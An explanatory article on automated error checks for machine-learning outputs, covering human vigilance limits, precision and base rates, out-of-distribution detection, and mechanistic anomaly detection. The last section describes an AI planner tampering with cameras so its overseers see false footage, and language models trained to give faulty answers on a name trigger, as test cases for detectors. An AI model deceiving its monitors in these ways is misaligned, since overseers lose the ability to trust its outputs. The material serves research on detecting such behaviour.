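# Automated error checks for machine-learning outputs: anomaly detection, adversarial testing and disagreement between models

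## Why error checks are automated, and how to score one

An automated error check picks out likely mistakes in a machine-learning model's outputs, so that nobody has to inspect every output. The model may be a language model that answers questions, a classifier that reads mammograms, or a coding agent, which writes and edits software with little supervision. All of them make mistakes, and a mistaken output often looks as fluent and tidy as a correct one. Having a person read everything is slow and expensive at the volumes these systems produce, and people are bad at finding a rare error in a long run of correct work.

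### What a person watching will miss

Psychologists first studied the problem during the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more blips the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. Norman Mackworth began investigating this for the Royal Air Force in 1943, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. In his Clock Test, people watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, reports that in many later experiments at least half of the decline came within the first 15 minutes.

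Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or abolish the decline in vigilance, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of 75 years of this research. Researchers still dispute what declines. Observers may lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from its background. They may keep their sensitivity but demand stronger evidence before they report anything, perhaps because they have learned how rare targets are. Or they may stop looking for stretches of time. Experiments in the 1960s gave contradictory answers on the first two explanations, and Klein and Feltmate note that the third is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the first two.

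People miss more targets when targets are rare, apart from any effect of time on the job. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a row of six disks appeared every two seconds and people looked for rows in which one disk was slightly larger. Such rows made up between 2% and 36% of the total. When targets were more common, people caught a larger share of them but also reported targets that were not there more often. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people who label training data also missed more targets as targets became rarer. In one of its studies, individuals missed over half the targets when 10% of the items were targets. Pooling more annotators' judgments reduced misses in most conditions but not in that one, because a vote does not help when each person misses more than half the targets.

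A reviewer of model outputs looks for rare targets, as Mackworth's subjects did, and she has an extra reason to relax because the system is usually right. Mackworth's percentages can't be assumed to apply to her, though, since she reads at her own pace and looks for errors of meaning rather than a flicker. Human-factors researchers use "complacency" to mean reduced monitoring of a machine that has proved reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, traced it to divided attention, when an operator's manual tasks compete with the automated one. A related term, "automation bias", means the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias persists with new AI tools, though its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and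 who is accountable.

Wrong suggestions from an AI system can greatly reduce even specialists' accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI system, and in 12 of 40 cases the suggestion was deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers in the study rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

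The evidence is mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups discounted correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The rates of accepting incorrect advice were only 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment tested only whether people follow wrong recommendations (errors of commission), not whether they overlook faults that nothing has drawn their attention to.

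In an experiment published in October 2026, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six Python programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code (*Looks Fine to Me*). In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input but passed the tests that came with the task. In the remaining two, the defect made those tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions told them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

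Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high after a miss as after a success, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have found the bad code. Time spent was a much better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they did not. Skill in Python helped, with advanced programmers resolving 57.1% and beginners 16.7%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Four of the six tasks contained a fault, so rarity cannot explain why participants missed defects in plausible code.

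People are also less likely to report an error if they have to correct it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse-gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction for each figure they marked as wrong accepted more of the wrong figures. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic trait did.

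### Score, threshold, action

Automating error checks avoids lapses caused by fatigue or boredom. Whatever the method, an automated check gives each output a score for how suspicious it is, compares the score with a threshold, and triggers an action when the score is over the threshold. For a system that extracts emissions figures from company reports, a crude score might be the factor by which a figure has changed since the previous year, with a threshold of three. If a company's emissions seem to have risen tenfold, the check flags the figure as possibly wrong. The system might then hold the figure back, run the extraction again or send the page to a person.

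Scoring an error check is hard because it requires a way to decide whether each output is correct. Software testers call this a test oracle, and it can be a reference answer, a rule or a suite of tests. Developers have one while building a model, because they test it on questions whose answers they already know, but people using the model mostly don't, since they would have little need of it if they knew the answers. The tests in the coding experiment were a partial oracle, and every silent defect passed them. For some decisions an oracle may never exist. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems and requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. They expect that bias to be difficult to prove, partly because the true outcome of many decisions is hard or even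 impossible to establish.

A check on live outputs therefore has to be label-free, meaning it works without the correct answers, and it needs an observable substitute for error. Anomaly detection flags unusual cases, on the reasoning that models do worst on material unlike their training data. Adversarial testing searches for inputs that make the model fail, usually before anyone relies on the model. Disagreement checks compare several answers to one question, from the same model or different ones, and treat conflict as a sign of error.

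None of these is the same as an error. A company's emissions may really jump after it buys a competitor, and an anomaly check will miss a wrong figure that is close to last year's. Several models can also give the same wrong answer, which leaves no disagreement to detect.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

Since a substitute can fail in both directions, no single number describes how good a check is. Three proportions do most of the work:

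- Recall is the share of all wrong outputs that the check flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the check flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact wrong.

Recall alone doesn't show how good a check is, because a check that flags everything has a recall of 100%. *Beyond detection rate* makes the same objection to vigilance research that counts only how many targets people catch, because that count depends both on how well people can tell targets from non-targets and on how readily they report a target.

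Precision is the figure that matters most to whoever has to deal with the flags, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong to begin with. Take 10,000 outputs of which 1% are wrong, so 100 wrong and 9,900 correct, and a check with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 90 of the 100 wrong outputs. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 correct ones, which is 495. Of the 585 flags, 90 are right, a precision of about 15%. With b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

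precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

The same check looks very different on streams with other base rates:

| Share of outputs wrong | True flags per 10,000 outputs | False flags per 10,000 outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

So as a model improves, its check will seem worse to the people who handle the flags. For the same reason, precision measured on a test set where half the answers are wrong is a poor guide to the check's precision on a deployed system that errs once in a hundred times.

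Researchers often report a different figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the check scores a random wrong output as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful because it does not require choosing a threshold and does not depend on the base rate, which makes results from different test sets easier to compare.

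A high AUROC can go with low precision for the same reason. If the scores of wrong and correct outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a check with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate has an AUROC of about 0.98. That looks nearly perfect, but the check's precision in the example is still only 15%. AUROC compares one wrong output with one correct output at a time, so it doesn't reflect how rare wrong outputs are. The stream contains 99 correct outputs for every wrong one, so a 5% false-alarm rate produces about five false alarms per wrong output.

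A stricter threshold raises precision but lowers recall. If the operator raises the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, recall drops to about 64%. The check then raises about 64 true flags and 50 false ones, so more than half of its flags are correct, but it misses 36 errors instead of 10. The AUROC is 0.98 at both thresholds. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a wasted review.

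Scoring a check requires outputs that someone has labeled right or wrong, even though the check itself runs without labels. Precision takes little extra work to measure because reviewers examine the flagged outputs anyway. Recall is harder to measure because it also requires finding the errors the check missed, which can be rare. At the original threshold, 10 of the 9,415 unflagged outputs are wrong, so a random sample of 500 of them would contain about 0.5 errors on average.

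### Attention that a flag calls for

A check with a precision of 15% is still useful, because it cuts the reviewer's reading from 10,000 outputs, of which one in a hundred is wrong, to 585, of which nearly one in six is wrong. She no longer has to keep watch for rare errors. She examines outputs the check has flagged as doubtful, and errors are common enough among them that she expects to find some. The experiments on rarity suggest that she will catch a larger share of the errors she is shown, unless she learns from the many false flags to dismiss every flag.

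The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, recommends this arrangement in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In its example, a system that decides on welfare claims should alert a human operator when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. It also warns that even a system that registers high uncertainty about a case may carry on if its designers built no mechanism for passing the case to a person.

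A flag draws attention to one output but does little to help people catch errors in later ones. Participants in the coding experiment readily recognised the faults that made the tests fail. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second group is tiny, and across all task orders an earlier visible failure made no difference to the catch rate, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it holds up, human reviewers will provide little protection against errors that an automated check misses.

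## Flagging unusual inputs and outputs

The emissions check in the previous section was a simple anomaly check on outputs. Most research on anomaly detection is instead about detecting unusual inputs to classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. For example, a photograph of an aeroplane is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on photographs of cats and dogs.

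### Scores from the classifier's probabilities

A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class, and a check that uses it flags outputs for which it is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this check in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, because correct answers tended to have higher maximum probabilities than wrong answers or answers to out-of-distribution inputs.

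The energy score uses the overall size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

E = −T log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)),

where T is a constant, often 1. It should be strongly negative for in-distribution inputs and closer to zero for others, as LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, explain. Logits of 9, 5 and 4 give the top class a probability of 97.6%, and so do logits of 4, 0 and −1, because softmax depends only on the differences. The energies are −9.02 and −4.02, so an energy check rates the second input as more suspicious, while a softmax check cannot tell the two apart.

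### Distance and density

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the average, allowing for how much the data normally vary in each direction. For a list of measurements h, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ (which records how each pair of measurements varies together), the squared distance is

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Suppose a system extracts emissions and energy use from company reports. A check expresses the yearly change in each as x and y, the number of standard deviations above or below the average change. In past reports the two changes have a correlation of 0.8, since companies that use more energy usually emit more. The formula then becomes

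d² = (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36.

If both figures are two standard deviations above average, d² is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4. If emissions are two above and energy use is two below, d² is 14.4/0.36, or 40. Both reports are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second breaks the usual pattern. If the changes follow a two-dimensional bell curve, only 1% of reports have a d² above 9.2, so that threshold would pass the first report and flag the second. The system may have misread a table in the second report, or the company may have switched to a dirtier fuel.

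To score an input to a classifier, researchers apply the same formula to its features, the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits. There may be hundreds or thousands of them. Each class has its own mean, and the score is the distance to the nearest one. (Researchers also compute anomaly scores on a network's internal activations to find outputs that it produced for unusual reasons.)

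Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the input's features to those of the k-th closest training example, r_k = ‖h − h₍k₎‖. It does not require computing means or assuming that the features are normally distributed. An input is suspicious if even the closest training examples are far away. A density score uses a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs themselves and assigns each input x a probability density p(x). The score, −log p(x), is high for inputs to which the model assigns a low density.

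### Unusual, unsure and wrong

The softmax and energy scores roughly measure the model's uncertainty, and the distance and density scores measure how unusual the input is. None of these scores measures whether the answer is wrong. The following cases show how uncertainty, unusual inputs and wrong answers don't always occur together.

| Case | Unusual input? | Unsure model? | Wrong output? |
|---|---|---|---|
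| A photo of a laptop on a desk, which the model labels "desk" after hesitating between the two | No | Yes | No |
| A dog that a car-and-truck classifier confidently labels "truck" | Yes | No | Yes |
| An ape of a breed absent from the training data, confidently labeled "ape" | Yes | No | No |
| An everyday photo of a cat, confidently labeled "dog" | No | No | Yes |

The first two rows come from experiments by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, were much less sure about images to which several labels apply, even though they came from the same collection. But a small network trained on cars and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

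The third row adapts an example from Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They distinguish the "outlier label", which records whether an input comes from outside the training distribution, from the "failure label", which records whether the classifier got it wrong. Jaeger and colleagues point out that researchers commonly say they want to detect failures but then test their methods on the outlier label.

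Any model with imperfect accuracy on ordinary inputs produces the errors in the last row. Li and colleagues used a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right on 96.3% of in-distribution test cases, so a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs would have flagged none of the remaining 3.7%. The same detector would flag every sentence pair based on image captions, which the model had not trained on, including those the model judged correctly.

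*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a more suitable target, which is to flag every input outside the model's scope. The scope is the set of inputs for which the model's output is correct. Different networks trained on the same data have different scopes, so an input may need flagging for one but not the other. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) also makes the target depend on the model.

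One way to distinguish unusual cases from wrong ones is to collect examples of failure beforehand. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot that reads industrial gauges. They trained one video-prediction model on successful inspections and another on failed ones, such as those in which something hid the needle. If only the failure model predicts a new video well, the system reports a known failure. If neither model does, for example because of glare, it reports an anomaly. Conformal methods set the thresholds for these decisions from scores on held-out examples. Ho and colleagues report over 90% accuracy in telling successes, known failures and anomalies apart on 135 short videos. The robot can then respond differently to each, but the system can recognize only the kinds of failure that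 someone has already recorded.

### Whether the scores can detect unusual inputs at all

Li and colleagues argue that scores based on features or logits are unreliable even at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A classifier learns whatever tells its training classes apart and has no reason to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. (In this literature, AUROC usually compares out-of-distribution inputs with in-distribution ones, rather than wrong outputs with correct ones.)

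Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error no feature-based score could remove. They trained a linear "oracle" classifier on features of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, which a real detector never has, and tested it on held-out examples. On ImageNet-OOD, a test set of images from classes outside the training set, the oracle's AUROC fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, even with features from the largest model they tested, which had learned from internet-scale data. They call this shortfall irreducible. That is a little strong, since a non-linear oracle might separate some images that a linear one cannot, but the result does suggest that the features lack some of the necessary information.

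A detector may miss unusual inputs even when the features contain the information needed to identify them. Li and colleagues reduced the features to the few dozen or few hundred combinations that best separated in-distribution images from one out-of-distribution collection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that helped with one collection hurt with others, so choosing them required knowing what kind of unusual input to expect.

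Logit-based scores also fail to separate uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether any label applies. At a threshold that flagged 5% of in-distribution images, the maximum softmax probability flagged only about a third of out-of-distribution ones, averaged over 14 models and three collections. On pictures of striped textures, it did about as well as chance. The language model's logit-based scores did no better than chance on sentence pairs from image captions, missing at least 95% of them at the same 5% threshold.

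The usual remedies helped only partly. One, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be unsure about out-of-distribution examples. It improved detection on most test sets, but accuracy fell by over 10% on images of known classes in an altered form. Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice. Larger models did better but still performed much worse than the oracle.

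*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) presents its findings as complementary to this argument. In 19 settings covering seven datasets, a classifier that could see the out-of-distribution labels separated in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. The information was mostly present in these settings, but the detectors lacked a way to find it. They were still useful. On scanned documents, when Balachandran removed one class at a time from training and then used it as the out-of-distribution class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. Li and colleagues have shown that these scores can fail badly and without warning, but not that they always fail.

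### When detection is learnable

Theoretical results are also mixed. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study when a procedure can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution samples alone. With any chosen probability below 1, the procedure must produce a rule whose error rate on a mixture of both kinds of input is within any chosen margin of the best possible. Detection is "uniformly learnable" if one sample size is enough for every pair of distributions under consideration, and "non-uniformly learnable" if the necessary sample size may depend on the distributions.

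If in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs can look identical, no rule can separate them perfectly. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection may not be learnable in either sense even if the two kinds never overlap. Any finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and an input that falls in a gap could be either an in-distribution case that the sample missed or an out-of-distribution one.

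Out-of-distribution detection becomes non-uniformly learnable if every out-of-distribution input is more than a known distance τ from every in-distribution one. Any input within τ of a training example must then be in-distribution, so the nearest-neighbour check with k = 1 and a threshold of τ can accept those inputs and flag all others. It never accepts an out-of-distribution input, and it wrongly flags fewer in-distribution ones as the sample grows. If the in-distribution region also has a limited width, a limited number of neighbourhoods of radius τ covers it, so one sample size works for all cases and detection becomes uniformly learnable.

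Two kinds of input that do not overlap are also non-uniformly learnable if either has a density that changes smoothly. In two or more dimensions, it is not enough for the in-distribution region to be convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks happen to satisfy conditions like these. The experiment with cats and dogs shows how easily a network can violate them. Cats and dogs look clearly different, but the network had mapped them to nearly the same features, so there was no distance τ for a check to use. An operator who does not know which unusual inputs will arrive also cannot measure τ in advance.

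### Why unfamiliar images can have high likelihood

Researchers have found that generative models can assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution ones, even though, unlike classifiers, they learn what the inputs look like rather than what separates the classes. The basic reason is that a low density p(x) does not imply a high probability that x is out-of-distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio of x's density among out-of-distribution inputs to its density among in-distribution ones, and a model trained only on in-distribution data estimates just the second.

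Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1. In-distribution inputs are numbers centred on 0, and out-of-distribution inputs are centred on 2. A model that fits the in-distribution data perfectly is also centred on 0, so its density score flags numbers far from 0 in either direction. It therefore rates an in-distribution −1 as more suspicious than an out-of-distribution 0.5, and the AUROC is about 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the data badly, but it then rates larger numbers as more suspicious. That happens to be the best possible rule here, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

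They found the same conflict in real models. When they fitted bell curves to the features of ImageNet photographs and deliberately made the fit worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD images steadily improved. Among models trained on photographs of faces, the AUROC for detecting everyday objects and animals eventually fell as the models became better at modelling faces.

High density is also a poor guide to what is typical when data have many dimensions. If 1,000 numbers each follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest where all of them are 0. But almost every sample lies about 32 (the square root of 1,000) from that point, because there is far more volume at that distance than near the centre. An input near the centre would be very unlike the training data but get a higher likelihood than any training example.

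Detection also depends on what a model learns about images. Earlier research cited by Li and colleagues traced the failures of normalizing flows, a type of generative model, to their learning correlations between nearby pixels rather than what an image shows. An unfamiliar image with familiar pixel patterns can therefore score as normal. Li and colleagues found something similar in a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. The model had trained only on ImageNet but could often reconstruct texture images accurately after noise had been added, and its loss failed badly as a score for detecting those textures. The loss worked reasonably well for detecting images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

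Likelihood can also mislead when a model learns finer distinctions than the check needs. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common and the model learns the frequency of each breed, it gives a typical dog a likelihood 100 times lower than a typical cat. A check that uses low likelihood to detect animals other than cats and dogs would then flag dogs first.

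Some researchers instead divide one likelihood by another. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend this as a principled method rather than a fix, and Bayes' rule supports them. But the ratio needs a second distribution to represent out-of-distribution inputs, and the detector will work poorly if that distribution is a bad guess.

### Finding mistakes instead of unusual inputs

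For checking outputs, it matters more how well the scores find mistakes, and the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, has done surprisingly well at this. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields on ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. For each score, they filtered out the most suspicious outputs and measured the error rate among the rest, averaged over all possible thresholds. The maximum softmax probability did best overall, ahead of more elaborate methods that had rarely been compared across fields.

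A larger comparison has since confirmed this for mistakes on ordinary inputs. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested 22 scores on two common types of image classifier, convolutional networks and vision transformers. For both types, scores based on the predicted probabilities, including the maximum softmax probability, best separated wrong answers from correct ones.

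Different scores did best when the task was to detect out-of-distribution images. On convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit did best when the unusual images resembled the training classes, and scores based on the geometry of the features did relatively better as the images became more different. On transformers, the scores that did best mostly measure how much of an input's features a simplified description fails to capture. An operator who picks a check because it does well on an out-of-distribution benchmark may therefore get a worse detector of ordinary mistakes.

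A score's performance can also vary with the dataset. In a 2024 comparison by LeVine and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.91 for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, but only 0.62 for those trained on ImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that a version that first rescales the features to a common length was the best score in 34% of comparisons on ImageNet, more than any other score, while the original version was best in 6%. On smaller datasets, the rescaled version usually beat the original but was rarely among the top scores.

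They also tried to predict which scores would work for a new classifier, using only the geometry of its features. When they moved from one convolutional network to another, the predicted shortlists had 55% to 80% less excess error than the best single score. On ImageNet models and on transformers, random shortlists of the same size did about as well as the predicted ones.

The best of the 22 does not necessarily catch most errors, and no score based on the model's confidence can catch a mistake that the model makes as confidently as a correct answer. These comparisons also covered only classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model that writes a paragraph has no such list, so the maximum softmax probability's high ranking on images is weak evidence of how well it would detect errors in written answers.

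### How a benchmark can change the result

A detector's benchmark results can depend on how the benchmark labels images the model misclassifies. Many benchmarks count every image from the original test set as in-distribution, including the misclassified ones. A detector is then penalized for flagging mistakes that a user would want flagged. LeVine and colleagues report that the failures of all the detectors they tested were concentrated on such images.

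Counting only correctly classified images as in-distribution can change which detection score ranks higher. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared the maximum softmax probability with GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. The softmax score was 27.54% worse than GradNorm at rejecting out-of-distribution images when all validation images counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only correctly classified ones did.

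Contamination can make a detector's scores too low or too high. According to Balachandran, earlier researchers found that in some widely used out-of-distribution test sets, more than half of the images showed objects from the training classes. A detector loses points for correctly treating these images as familiar. Pre-training can instead raise scores. Li and colleagues saw AUROC jump for models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplies the ImageNet-OOD test images. Those models had already seen the classes they were supposed to flag as unfamiliar.

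Balachandran found a more extreme case while auditing a detector on scanned documents. Its AUROC was 0.326, meaning it tended to rate the supposedly unusual documents as more normal than the normal ones. Memos served as the out-of-distribution class, but they had been included in both the classifier's training data and the data used to fit the detector, so the detector correctly rated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from both datasets and retrained the classifier, the AUROC for memos rose to 0.911.

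With the leak, a classifier with access to the labels could separate memos from the other documents perfectly, while every detector without labels did poorly. Balachandran's test for this pattern caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It flagged only one of 24 pairs of standard datasets, and that pair is hard to separate even without a leak. This mistake therefore seems uncommon when the two kinds of image come from separate datasets, and the risk is in benchmarks that split a single dataset by class.

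Even without a leak, when a dataset is split by class, an anomaly detector can score unusual inputs as more normal than the rest. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, removed one class at a time from three image datasets, fitted three anomaly detectors to the remaining classes and tested whether they flagged the missing class as unusual. With the raw pixels of Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple clothing images, the result was below chance in only 3% of cases. With CIFAR-10 it was below chance in 43%, because images of the missing class often lay closer to the bulk of the data than many normal images did. Reversing the score would bring those cases above chance but push the others below it, so an operator who doesn't know what kind of unusual input will arrive can't know whether to reverse it.

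## Flagging unusual internal activations

The distance scores in the previous section use a classifier's features to measure how unusual an input is. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses similar measurements to detect when a model arrived at its output in an unusual way, even if the input and output look ordinary. The measurements are usually activations, the numbers that each layer of a network computes and passes to the next. A developer records activations on trusted cases, where someone has confirmed that the model worked properly, and fits a statistical description to them, such as a mean and a covariance matrix. The check flags any new case whose activations do not match that description. Unlike probes trained on labeled errors, it needs no examples of mistakes.

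### A diamond that only appears safe

The idea grew out of a problem about unreliable sensors. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever really happens. The model would have to represent the tampering internally to predict its effects, but the predicted footage would not reveal it.

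The following year, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and Xu worked, proposed a solution in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which uses the example of a diamond in a vault. In the trusted cases, the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera because the diamond is still there. If a thief swaps it for a replica between two frames of video, the model still predicts the same picture, but the usual explanation for that prediction no longer holds.

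ARC describes the task with a function f that combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. On trusted data, f(x) varies around its mean E[f]. For a new input x*, ARC wants to know how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that cause the usual variation. If those mechanisms explain little of it, the case is anomalous. This differs from out-of-distribution detection, because a model can process a strange input in the usual way or a routine input in a strange way. When ARC made the proposal, it had no adequate definition of an explanation and was trying to develop a mathematical one. Most experiments have instead used a cruder test of whether the activations resemble those on trusted cases.

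### Alice's answers and Bob's

Testing such a check requires a model that reaches its answers in two known ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by further training eight language models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions. They trained each model to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule if it contained "Bob". The faulty rule for addition raises the first digit of the sum by one, so the model should accept 12 + 14 = 36. When the question is whether a city has more than 30,000 people, the faulty rule is to answer yes only if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries, which sometimes gives the right answer for a bad reason.

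Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector only to Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, because in practice people can verify a model's answers only to easy enough questions. For each layer, they trained a probe, a simple linear formula that predicts Alice's answer from that layer's activations. A model with 32 layers would give 32 numbers for each question. They fitted a multidimensional bell curve to these sets of numbers and scored new cases by their Mahalanobis distance from its mean. They then tested whether the scores could separate Bob's answers to the hardest quarter of the questions from Alice's answers to equally hard ones.

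The best kinds of probe gave an average AUROC of 0.95. With one of them, the AUROC was at least 0.99 on eight tasks and between 0.79 and 0.88 on three others, where the models' answers as Bob differed less from their answers as Alice. The twelfth task, on city populations, was left out because it had only one correct answer among its easy questions. The detection may work partly because probes on middle layers usually pointed to the correct answer even when the model went on to give Bob's, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the output. The layers would then conflict, which they rarely did for Alice.

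But a detector could do well just by responding to the name in the prompt. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted examples contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test contained the other twelve and twelve Bob-like names, all new to the detector. In a comparison using one detector on one model, the extra names made detection worse, or no better, on every task except modular addition, so some of the early success probably came from detecting names.

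### Which tasks the detectors could handle

Johnston and colleagues tried several kinds of feature on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest were the raw activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these as a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, in the hope that each number stands for one concept. Attribution features estimate how much each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, contributed to the answer. If S is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", a is the head's output and ā is its average output, then replacing a with ā changes S by about

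ΔS ≈ (ā − a)ᵀ ∂S/∂a.

They combined these features with several scoring rules. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which is high when a case lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours. For sparse autoencoders, they also counted the features active on a new case but on none of the trusted ones.

Detectors based on activations, attributions or probes had average AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 on Mistral and 0.64 to 0.76 on Llama. On Mistral, a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from true statements reached only 0.64, and a test of how much the answer shifted when the prompt suggested "no" performed at chance. Results varied greatly between tasks. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors fitted only to trusted examples, with the best detector's score in brackets.

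| Task | Bob's rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five tasks) | For addition, raise the first digit of the sum | 0.86–0.96 (0.98–1.00) | 0.89–0.97 (1.00) |
| Does the city have over 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | Is its longitude above zero? | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58), rule not learned |
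| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second contain a negation? | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56), rule not learned |
| Is the review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive ones? | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
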